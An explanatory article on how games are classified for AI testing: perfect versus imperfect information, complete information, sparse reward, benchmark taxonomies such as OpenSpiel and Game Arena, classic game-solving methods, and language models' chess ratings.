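# Perfect information, imperfect information and sparse reward: how games are classified for testing AI systems

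## What do perfect information, imperfect information and sparse reward mean?

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence (AI) since about 1950, when Claude Shannon and Alan Turing each designed a chess program that no computer of the day could run. Checkers, backgammon, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft followed. Researchers now also test general AI models on puzzles and games that the models weren't built to play. Reports of these tests usually sort the games by type. Chess is a game of "perfect information", poker is a game of "imperfect information", and a puzzle has "sparse reward" if it gives the player no feedback until it is solved.

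The three labels come from two fields, although they are often listed together as if each were a separate kind of game. Perfect and imperfect information are terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and they describe what a player knows. Sparse reward is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and it describes the feedback the program gets.

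### Games as trees

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves they can choose, any chance events, a payoff to each player at the end, and a description of what each player observes during play. For example, Ann puts a coin under a cup, heads or tails up, and Ben guesses which. Ann pays Ben a dollar if he is right, and he pays her a dollar if he is wrong.

The game can be drawn as a game tree. The point at the top represents Ann's decision, and two lines run down from it, one for heads and one for tails. Each line ends at a point where Ben must guess, and two more lines run down from each of those points, one per guess. The four ends show the payoffs. Ben gains 1 and Ann loses 1 if the guess matches the coin, and the reverse if it does not. Each point in the tree is a position, and a route from top to bottom is one complete play of the game. Where dice or shuffled cards decide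 what happens next, the point represents a chance event (economists often call chance "Nature"), and each line from it has a fixed probability.

The tree does not yet show whether Ben can see the coin. He can see it through a glass cup, so he knows which of his two positions he is in, but he cannot see it through a tin one. Game theorists show this uncertainty by drawing a loop around the two points. They call the contents of the loop an information set, which is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Harold Kuhn, the mathematician who gave game trees their present form in the early 1950s, required that no two positions in a set lie on the same play. The economist Rasmusen (2009), in slides for a game theory textbook, adds that a player must have the same moves available at every position in a set. Otherwise the player could work out the position from the options.

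Hidden cards give players imperfect information. Kuhn devised a small poker game for two players with a three-card deck, which MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses as its running example. If the player who acts first holds the queen, the opponent may have the jack or the king. The first player can't tell these two positions apart, so they belong to the same information set.

The coin game is also zero-sum, which *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines as a two-person game where the payoffs always add up to zero. With the glass cup, Ben wins every time. With the tin cup, Ann can avoid having a habit that Ben could learn by tossing the coin and leaving it as it falls. This is a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. Against it, Ben wins half the time whatever he guesses. If Ben also guesses at random with equal chances, Ann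 can do no better than break even on average. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium.

### Perfect information and complete information

A game has perfect information when every information set in its tree contains exactly one position, so the player to move knows everything that has happened so far. If any information set contains more than one position, the game has imperfect information.

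*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines perfect information formally in terms of a game's histories. A history *h* is the full sequence of actions up to some point, including chance actions. The player to move sees only an information state *s*, and H(*s*) is the set of all histories that would look the same to that player. Perfect information is the special case in which |H(*s*)| = 1 for every *s*.

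The size of that set affects how a game-playing program plans. A chess program can simulate future moves from the real position, but a poker program must first make up a deal that fits what it has seen. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn written rules into working game code. For imperfect-information games, they required the code to include one extra function that produces such a deal.

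Complete information is often confused with perfect information because the names are similar. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguishes them in a footnote. Complete information concerns what the players know about the rules, which for him include the payoffs and the moves open to each player, while perfect information concerns what they know about earlier moves, including chance moves. He took the idea of complete information from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which laid the foundations of game theory. Poker has complete but imperfect information because everyone knows the rules and wants the pot, but nobody sees the other hands. A game can also have perfect but incomplete information, as when a child plays chess against a grandfather who may be trying to lose. The child sees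 every move but doesn't know which result the grandfather wants.

Rasmusen says that before 1967, theorists called a game one of incomplete information to mean that they could not analyse it. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. A firm's price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it believes the rival believes about the firm's costs, and so on without end.

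Harsanyi removed the regress by adding a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws both firms' costs and how much each firm learns about the other. Each firm sees its own draw but not its rival's, and both know the probabilities. The firms now lack information about an earlier chance move rather than about the rules, so the new game has complete but imperfect information. Harsanyi called this only a partial answer because it doesn't define good play in the new game, but game theory had standard methods for that kind of problem.

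In an example from Rasmusen, Jones thinks that a game has payoff table A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.2. Smith knows which table it is. In the converted game, chance draws the table and only Smith sees the draw. Suppose Smith plays "Large" under A and B and "Small" under C. When Jones sees Large, he can rule out C, and his probability for A rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. A poker player makes the same calculation when revising a guess about an opponent's hand after a raise.

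To make the conversion, somebody must be able to list the possible sets of rules and put a probability on each. In Harsanyi's main case, all the players' beliefs must also come from one shared set of probabilities. Unlike a card player, someone who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions mostly has no such list.

It also made the terms less clear. Many economists now speak of incomplete information whenever chance moves first and at least one player does not see the result, which includes ordinary poker. Rasmusen prefers this usage and calls the older definition meaningless, because a game is not properly defined until its rules specify what the players know. For testing AI, the older sense is still more useful because it distinguishes a machine that does not know the cards from one that does not know the rules.

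### The dispute over dice

Backgammon has perfect information under the strict definition, even though no one can see the next roll of the dice. Players see the whole board and every past roll, so each information set (the positions a player might currently be in) contains only one position.

Plenty of game theory follows this line. Li and colleagues build chance moves into their general definition of a game and do not remove them when they come to perfect information. Osborne and Rubinstein, in *A course in game theory*, treat chance moves under perfect-information and imperfect-information games alike. Rasmusen gives chance a scale of its own: a game is one of "certainty" if chance makes no move after any player has moved, and one of "uncertainty" if it does. He sets his students a list of odd ways to deal poker and asks them to classify each. His definitions give these results for five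 of them:

| How the cards come out | What the players do not know when they bet | Information | Does chance act after the betting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All face up | Nothing | Perfect | No |
| All face up, then one more card each after the betting | The card to come | Perfect | Yes |
| All face down; players look at their own | The other hands | Imperfect | No |
| All face down; nobody looks | Every hand | Imperfect | No |
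| All face up, then each player secretly discards one | The other players' discards | Imperfect | No |

The strict definition awkwardly separates two games in which a sensible player would bet the same way. In one, the extra card is dealt after the betting. In the other, a card is dealt face down before the betting and nobody looks at it. In both games, no bettor knows anything about the card that the others don't, but only the first game has perfect information.

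Some authors classify games of chance differently. Mycielski (1992), in *Games with Perfect Information*, a handbook chapter on the mathematics of such games, excludes backgammon because it involves chance. He studies games whose result depends only on the players' choices, so his formal definition does not include dice rolls. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs with a preface from 2020, leaves the question open. He calls games of chance a special form of "(im)perfect information" and notes that people sometimes count them as perfect. His table of famous games lists chess as "perfect", poker as "imperfect" and backgammon as "chance".

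That column combines two questions, whether any past event is hidden and whether chance will affect later play. For poker the answer to both is yes, but the table can show only one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already listed perfect or imperfect information and the influence of chance as separate topics in their preface. It is clearer to call backgammon a perfect-information game with chance. Plaat still has a point, because a program playing a game with dice has to average over the possible rolls and can lose even if it plays flawlessly.

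### Reward, dense and sparse

In a game tree, the payoffs come only at the end. In reinforcement learning, the program receives a numerical reward after each action. The reward may be positive, negative or zero, and the program tries to collect as much as it can.

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that determines the next state, a reward function R that assigns a number to every transition, and a discount factor γ, greater than 0 and at most 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many versions let T be random, so that the model can include dice rolls. The program looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the discounted sum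 Σ γᵗrₜ as large as possible. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 10 adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the sum, so earlier rewards count for more.

In a partially observed Markov decision process, the program gets an observation instead of the state itself. Several states may produce the same observation, so the program often has to remember earlier observations to work out which state it is in. The definition in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds a set of observations and a function that links them to the states. Partial observability is the reinforcement learning counterpart of imperfect information, and *Representations of Games*, part of an AI textbook, uses "partially observable game" and "imperfect-information game" interchangeably.

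Reward is dense when a program gets useful feedback on most steps and sparse when it hardly ever does. A maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else has sparse reward. If the designer also rewards the program for each step that brings it nearer the exit, the same maze has dense reward. Adding rewards in this way is called reward shaping. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that it can lead a program towards a poor solution.

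An experiment in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same task can have dense or sparse reward, depending on the feedback the program gets. A program learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Under the dense scheme, its reward depended on the direction and size of each move, with 100 points for reaching the target. Under the sparse scheme, it lost one point per step, whatever it did, and got the same 100 points at the target. The program learned more slowly with sparse reward but had caught up by the end of training.

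The experimenters call a scheme with a constant penalty of one point sparse even though the penalty is not zero, which is reasonable because a reward that never varies gives the agent no direction. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) has a definition that covers this case. It takes the reward that most transitions in a task give as the base reward. If E is the set of all transitions and E⁺ is the set of those that give more than the base, the reward density is |E⁺| / |E|. A maze with 400 possible steps, two of which lead to the exit, has a density of 0.005. Reward is sparse when the density is above zero and far below 1. The definition sets no threshold, so it can rank tasks by density but cannot divide them into sparse and non-sparse ones.

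*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also argues that a low density of rewards does not by itself make a task hard. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* makes the related criticism that counting rewards measures how often they come but ignores how they depend on earlier events.

### One game, several labels

"Perfect information" describes what the players know, "turn-based" describes when they move, and "sparse reward" describes how often they get feedback. Chess can fit all three labels, since nothing is hidden, the players alternate moves, and a learning program's reward is very sparse if it gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end. Poker has imperfect information because some cards are hidden, and it gives feedback sooner than chess, at the end of each hand. In Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, all the pieces are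 visible, but the players commit their orders at the same time, which game theorists count as a form of imperfect information. The 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, has one player who sees everything, and the programmer chooses how sparse the reward is.

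## How are games sorted when they serve as AI tests?

Anyone who builds an AI test from games has to choose the games and explain what they cover. There is no standard way to do this. Some researchers record several properties of each game separately. Others sort the games into a short list of categories, which often mixes different properties.

### Separate labels for separate properties

*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free software library of games and game-playing programs that records each of a game's fixed properties separately. For example, OpenSpiel's reference pages list tic-tac-toe as having players who move in turn, no random events, perfect information and zero-sum payoffs. Leduc poker, a small version of poker made for research, has random events and imperfect information.

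The library distinguishes games in five ways:

- Move order: the players act in turn or all at once.
- Chance: the game is deterministic or has random events. According to OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026), most of the games treat chance as an extra player who deals the cards or rolls the dice.
- Information: the game has perfect or imperfect information.
- Payoffs: let uᵢ(z) be player i's payoff after a complete play z. A game is constant-sum if Σ uᵢ(z) = k for every z, and zero-sum if k = 0. If all players always get the same payoff, they have identical interests. A game with no restriction on the total is general-sum.
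- Timing of reward: some games pay along the way and others only at the end. In tic-tac-toe, OpenSpiel gives no reward until the game is over.

Knowing one of a game's labels tells you little about the others. Chess and backgammon both have perfect information, but only backgammon has dice. Dark Hex, a board game in which neither player can see the other's stones, has imperfect information but no random events. A game can also have hidden information without having opponents. In Hanabi, a card game listed in the OpenSpiel library's catalogue, *Available games*, players see everyone's cards except their own and must all cooperate to win.

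Games with simultaneous moves, such as rock, paper, scissors, are harder to label because there is no obvious past event to hide. Lanctot and colleagues describe an equivalent version of rock, paper, scissors in which one player writes down a choice and places it face down before the other chooses. The second player cannot tell which of three positions the game has reached, so the information is imperfect. OpenSpiel can convert simultaneous games into turn-based ones in this way.

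OpenSpiel's catalogue is inconsistent about whether a game has perfect information when players choose without seeing each other's choices. It lists the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other, as a game of perfect information. But it lists a three-player version of matching pennies, in which players try to match or oppose each other's choices, as a game of imperfect information. The catalogue labels move order separately, so readers can still see that players in both games move simultaneously.

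### Short lists of categories

Tests of language models often use simpler schemes. *GTBench* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten games using three pairs of labels: complete or incomplete information, static or dynamic play, and deterministic or probabilistic outcomes. Players choose at the same time in a static game and take turns in a dynamic one. Each game gets one label from each pair, so the scheme works much like OpenSpiel's.

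In *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) classify each of their benchmark's eight games as either cooperative, betraying or sequential. They had ten copies of a language model play each game together.

Under one definition, a cooperative game is one in which the Nash equilibrium is also the best result for the group. One example is Divide the Dollar, in which each player asks for part of 100 cents. If the requests total 100 or less, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. With N players, the equilibrium is for each to ask for 100/N cents.

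In a betraying game, a player gains by letting the others down, and the equilibrium usually leaves the group worse off. In the Public Goods Game, N players secretly decide how many tokens to put into a pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor R, which is more than 1 and less than N, and divides it equally among all the players. A player gets back only R/N of each token they contribute, so with ten players and R = 2, they lose 0.8 of each token. The selfish choice is to contribute nothing, although everybody would double their tokens if they all contributed everything.

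The two sequential games are a shooting contest and a negotiation in which pirates divide gold. The "cooperative" and "betraying" categories are based on payoffs, but the "sequential" category is based on move order. All six cooperative and betraying games have simultaneous moves, so the scheme has no pair of simultaneous and sequential games with matching payoffs. Huang and colleagues also note that the sequential games have more complicated rules. A low score on them could therefore reflect the turn-taking, the payoffs or the rules.

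Huang and colleagues also use "imperfect information" and "incomplete information" in nearly the opposite way to Harsanyi. They call a sealed-bid auction a game of imperfect information because bidders do not know how much the others value the item. They use "incomplete information" for a game in which players who stay home from a bar do not learn how many people went. Under Harsanyi's definitions, the unknown valuations make information incomplete because they affect the payoffs, and the unknown attendance makes it imperfect because it is a past event. OpenSpiel's catalogue lists its sealed-bid auction as a game of both imperfect and incomplete information.

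*Board Game Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes a test for language models that runs on OpenSpiel. It sorts games into perfect-information games such as Connect Four, hidden-information games such as Kuhn poker, and "matrix games", which last one round and have payoffs that fit in a table. Its matrix games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies, have simultaneous moves, so by the usual definition they are also imperfect-information games.

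### Game Arena's rules and skills

Game Arena is a public platform where language models play against each other. Google DeepMind runs it with Kaggle, a data science competition site. The platform began with chess, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Kelly contrasts chess, a game of perfect information, with the two new games, which have imperfect information. According to Kelly, Werewolf tests communication and the ability to spot deception, while poker tests the ability to manage risk.

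By November 2026 the platform had a more detailed scheme, which *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies to ten games. The scheme has two layers, one describing the rules and the other the skills a player needs.

The rules table has columns for perfect information, the number of players, any advantage from moving first, whether the game is zero-sum and whether it has been solved. A game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, so the last column records mathematical progress rather than a rule of the game. Plomecka and colleagues also name chance, communication and planning horizon among the properties that guided their choice of games, but the table has no columns for these. It also lacks columns for move order and the timing of reward.

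The table divides the games into two-player games with perfect information, two-player games with imperfect information, and team games. Both team games also have hidden information. In Word Association, one partner knows which secret words belong to the team and gives clues to the other, who doesn't. The partners win or lose together, so the game is zero-sum only between teams. In Coin Game, each team can see its own board but not the other team's. Games with the same name can hide different information. In OpenSpiel's Coin Game, all players see the board but not each other's preferences.

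For the skills layer, 15 AI researchers who specialise in games or are enthusiasts rated the games on six skills. The scale runs from 0, meaning that the game does not need the skill, to 5, meaning that the skill defines the game. The raters were volunteers, none had worked on the paper, and they skipped games they didn't know. Plomecka and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The table gives the average ratings, rounded to one decimal place:

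| Game | Planning | Tactics | Spatial reasoning | Uncertainty and belief | Social reasoning | Language | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Checkers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Four in a Row | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14 | 0.82 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 8 | 0.77 |
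| Lines of Action | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Heads-up poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Dark Hex | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Coin Game | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.44 |

Overall agreement was 0.745. The raters agreed more about the five perfect-information games, where alpha was between 0.77 and 0.82, than about the other five, where it was between 0.34 and 0.70. Alpha was lowest for Dark Hex and Coin Game, which only four and three raters rated, respectively. But all 15 raters rated poker, and its alpha was only 0.62, so a shortage of raters cannot explain that result.

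Plomecka and colleagues argue that a game's demands follow from its rules, but they give no formula for deriving the ratings from the rules. For example, their instructions define a score of 0 for "uncertainty and belief" as a game in which both players observe everything. All five perfect-information games fit this definition, but their average scores range from 0.2 to 1.0. Some raters may have been thinking of uncertainty about the opponent's next move.

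The ratings still show differences that the rules table leaves out. The table groups Dark Hex with poker because both hide information, but Dark Hex's ratings are closer to those of chess on four of the six skills (planning, spatial reasoning, social reasoning and language). A model that does badly at Dark Hex might therefore have trouble with hidden stones or with board games in general.

### Twelve games compared

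The next table uses separate labels for twelve games that AI researchers have used or discussed as tests. Some may be unfamiliar. In Stratego, players can see where the enemy pieces are but not their ranks. In Goofspiel, players bid cards for a series of prizes. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s video game about exploring an underground maze, and NetHack is a game set in a dungeon that changes each time. Minecraft is a video game about exploring and building in a large world. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

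The entries assume the ordinary rules and a typical test.

| Game | Hidden information | Chance | Move order | Players and payoffs | Rules told? | When reward arrives | Fixed end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None | None | In turn | 2, zero-sum | Yes | End of game | Yes |
| Checkers | None | None | In turn | 2, zero-sum | Yes | End of game | Yes |
| Backgammon | None | Dice | In turn | 2, zero-sum | Yes | End of game | Yes |
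| Heads-up poker | Opponent's cards | Shuffled deck | In turn | 2, zero-sum | Yes | End of each hand | Yes |
| Stratego | Ranks of enemy pieces | None | In turn, after a secret set-up | 2, zero-sum | Yes | End of game | Yes |
| Goofspiel | Current bids, sometimes past bids | Order of prizes, in most versions | At once | 2 or more, usually zero-sum | Yes | After each prize or at the end | Yes |
| Diplomacy | Current orders, private talks | None | At once | 7 rivals who can form alliances | Yes | End of game | A win or an agreed draw |
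| Werewolf | Other players' roles | Deal of roles | Mixed: open talk, secret choices | 2 teams, zero-sum between them | Yes | End of game | Yes |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Disputed | Usually added by testers | Real time | 1 player | Usually not | Rare events, such as picking up a key | When lives run out |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Little, apart from the rules | Little or none | Step by step | 1 player | No | When a level is complete | Yes |
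| NetHack | Unexplored map, unknown items | Map, items, combat | Step by step | 1 player | Varies | Tester decides | Victory or death, unless the tester adds another |
| Minecraft | Unexplored world | World layout, creatures | Real time | 1 or more, no set payoffs | Varies | Tester decides | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Goofspiel and Diplomacy have hidden information partly because their players move simultaneously. OpenSpiel also has a setting that hides past bids in Goofspiel. Lanctot and colleagues suggest Goofspiel as a template for programmers adding a simultaneous-move game and poker as a template for adding an imperfect-information game, but OpenSpiel's current catalogue lists both games as having imperfect information.

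OpenSpiel's catalogue lists Atari video games, which include Montezuma's Revenge, as having perfect information. Montezuma's Revenge shows only one room of its maze at a time, but the maze is the same in every game. If nothing is random, a lone player who remembers every move knows everything that has happened so far, even without knowing what is in the next room. A new player doesn't know how the game works, which is incomplete information in Harsanyi's sense. NetHack, by contrast, lays out its levels at random. A player who arrives on a new level has not seen the result of a chance event that has already taken place, so the information is imperfect.

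The "rules told" column depends on the test as well as the game. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues print an example of the prompt a language model receives in Kuhn poker. It gives the game's name, the model's card, the betting so far and the legal moves, but not which cards are in the deck or which card wins. The model has to know these things from its training. A model may also have been trained on guides to NetHack and Minecraft, even if the tester provides no instructions.

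Testers also have a lot of control over the last two columns. MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tests out of NetHack, lets a researcher choose which events earn a reward, how large the reward is, whether a player can collect it more than once, and which events end the game. Two tests based on NetHack can therefore have different entries for reward and for a fixed end.

Sparse reward describes how a game gives rewards, which is separate from whether it hides information. Chess and Stratego are classified the same way by reward, although only Stratego hides information. OpenSpiel's catalogue also includes Deep Sea, a one-player game with perfect information and no chance, which researchers designed to test whether a program can explore well enough to find a reward. Deep Sea would fall into two categories in a list that treated "sparse reward", "perfect information" and "imperfect information"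 as alternatives.

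## What does a perfect-information game test?

In a perfect-information game, each player knows everything that has happened so far, so the difficulty is working out where the available moves lead. Chess, checkers and Go therefore mainly test how well a player looks ahead and judges positions. A player with unlimited time could find the right move by calculation alone.

### Working backwards from the end

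Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best first move by starting with the smallest piles and working up, a method game theorists call backward induction.

If one, two or three counters are left, the player to move takes them all and wins. If four are left, the player to move loses, because every move leaves the opponent one, two or three. With five, six or seven, the player to move can win by leaving four.

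| Counters left | Result for the player to move | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | Take 1 |
| 2 | Win | Take 2 |
| 3 | Win | Take 3 |
| 4 | Loss | No good move |
| 5 | Win | Take 1, leaving 4 |
| 6 | Win | Take 2, leaving 4 |
| 7 | Win | Take 3, leaving 4 |

The first player should take three. If the opponent then takes *k* counters, the first player takes the remaining 4 − *k* and wins.

This plan beats beginners and experts alike, so the first player doesn't need to predict how the opponent will play or be unpredictable. In the coin game with the tin cup, Ann had to choose at random because Ben could learn her habits. Here the opponent sees every move before replying, so choosing at random wouldn't hide anything. Knowing the opponent helps only when the best guaranteed result isn't good enough. A player facing four counters will lose against perfect play, but can still choose the move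 most likely to provoke a mistake.

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a theorem about chess that holds for any finite two-player, zero-sum game with perfect information and no chance events. Either one of the players can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. A simple proof uses backward induction, which starts by labeling every final position as a win, a loss or a draw. It then works back one move at a time, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can reach. Because the game tree is finite, the labels eventually reach the starting position. Zermelo's own proof was different, as Schwalbe and Walker (2001) explain in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*.

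Backward induction also works for games with dice if each roll gets the average value of its outcomes.

### Solved games

Zermelo's theorem implies that chess has a correct result, but nobody knows what it is. A game is weakly solved when someone has found the result of perfect play from the starting position and a way to achieve it. It is strongly solved when someone has done this for every legal position, as in the table above for seven counters.

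Victor Allis weakly solved Connect Four in 1988 and found that the first player can force a win. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did the same for checkers in 2007, after nearly two decades of intermittent computing, and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Hiroki Takizawa reported in 2023 that Othello is also a draw. Plomecka and colleagues note that Dots and Boxes has been solved only on some small boards, and Lines of Action only on boards up to 6 × 6. Chess has complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces.

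A solved game can still be a useful test for a language model that has not memorised the solution. The solution also lets a tester check whether each move gave away a win or a draw. If the first player can force a win, as in Connect Four, each player has to move first in half the games.

### Searching games that are too big to solve

Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, far too many for a computer to examine. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and giving each resulting position an approximate score, based on factors such as the number of pieces on each side. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest, which is why the method is called minimax.

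Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers developed in the 1950s and 1960s, gives the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose a program is comparing moves A and B, and the opponent's best reply to A leaves a score of 3. If the program then finds a reply to B that leaves a score of 2, B can't be worth more than 2, so the program can reject it without checking the other replies. "Alpha" is the best score the program can already guarantee, and "beta" is the best the opponent can guarantee. The program stops examining a branch as soon as alpha is at least as high as beta.

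With 35 possible moves in each position, a search four moves deep reaches 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta needs to score only 2,449 of them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined this kind of search with special hardware that examined about 200 million positions a second.

The same approach worked badly in Go. There are often more than 200 legal moves, and programmers could not find a simple way to score an unfinished position. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a position by sampling how games from it might end. The program repeats four steps:

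1. Follow the most promising moves through the part of the tree built so far.
2. Add a new position to the tree.
3. Play the game to the end from there with fast, partly random moves.
4. Record the result for every position along the route.

The program has to divide its trials between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year, is to choose the move with the highest value of *w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). Here *w* is the number of wins after the move, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the total number of trials for all moves from the position, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose move A has won 36 of 60 trials and move B has won 22 of 40. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.877 and B scores 0.889, so the program tries B next, although A has won a larger share of its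 trials.

AlphaGo, from DeepMind, added neural networks to this search to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The networks learned first from human games and then from self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, dropped the human games and started with nothing but the rules. Its network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. AlphaZero improved the network by repeating a cycle:

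1. The network guides a tree search from the current position.
2. AlphaZero plays a move, favouring those that the search examined most often.
3. It continues until the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates are closer to the actual result.

The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network is trained to match its choices. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero learned chess this way in four hours, according to Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, and then beat Stockfish, the leading chess engine (a program that plays chess). Some chess programmers objected that the first match had handicapped Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

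### Elo ratings and their anchors

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 1800 should score 0.76 per game against a player rated 1600, or 76 points from 100 games. Only the gap matters, so the result would be the same for players rated 800 and 600.

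A tester can rate a language model on a human scale by having it play an engine whose rating is known. Suppose the model scores 7.5 points in 30 games against an engine rated 1000. Its average score is 0.25, which corresponds to a rating of about 809 under the Elo formula. With several engines, the tester finds the rating at which the model's total expected score equals its actual score. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, and its uncertainty formula gives a 95% range of roughly ±144 points for this example. A model that wins every game or loses every game gets no finite rating.

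Some ratings are not tied to human ratings. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess test that sets the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rating of 1,325 therefore means only that it is 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2. The platform separately estimates models' ratings on the human scale by having them play Stockfish at several strengths.

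### How well language models play chess

When Google launched Game Arena in August 2025, it said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised engines would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". That is still true, but the best language models have improved a lot.

OpenAI's o3 won the first Game Arena chess exhibition. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* lists o3's estimated human rating as 1686, ahead of Grok 4 at 1395, but Kolasani and colleagues rated o3 at 758. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, and some lost to a program that chose moves at random. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100* lists ChessArena's rating for o3 as 1436.

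*ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Anthropic's Claude of results from a public leaderboard, rates the best model in July 2026 at 1149. Among newer models, the website chessbenchllm rates Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (released in November 2026) at 2243, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867.

| Source of ratings | Models tested | o3's rating | Best language model | Scale | Treatment of illegal moves |
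|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessdom, on Game Arena | 2025 | 1686 | o3, 1686 | Estimated human rating | Loss after four failed attempts |
| Kolasani and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 758, at low effort | o3, 758 | Chess.com, using the Dragon engine | Model can ask for a list of legal moves; repeated failure loses |
| Wizwand, on ChessArena | 2025 | 1436 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1450 | Maia-1100 is rated 1979 | List of legal moves supplied |
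| *ChessBench* | Up to July 2026 | Not in the top five | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 1149 | Its own | Illegal moves forfeit games |
| chessbenchllm | Up to November 2026 | 1334 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2243 | Lichess, using Maia and other programs | One retry, then forfeit |

The ratings for o3 differ by more than 900 points, partly because they use different scales. According to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, ratings from different groups of players are not comparable. Maia-1100, for example, is rated 1979 on ChessArena and 1628 on chessbenchllm. ChessArena's rating for o3 is also based on only eight games.

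The harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves, also differs between tests. Kolasani and colleagues start a new conversation for each move and don't show the model the earlier moves. Game Arena gives the model the current position and the full move history, but no list of legal moves.

The time a model spends reasoning can matter even more. On chessbenchllm, Gemini 3 Flash Preview is rated 649 at low reasoning effort and 1866 at medium. Kolasani and colleagues also tested o3 at low effort, so their rating may understate what the model can do.

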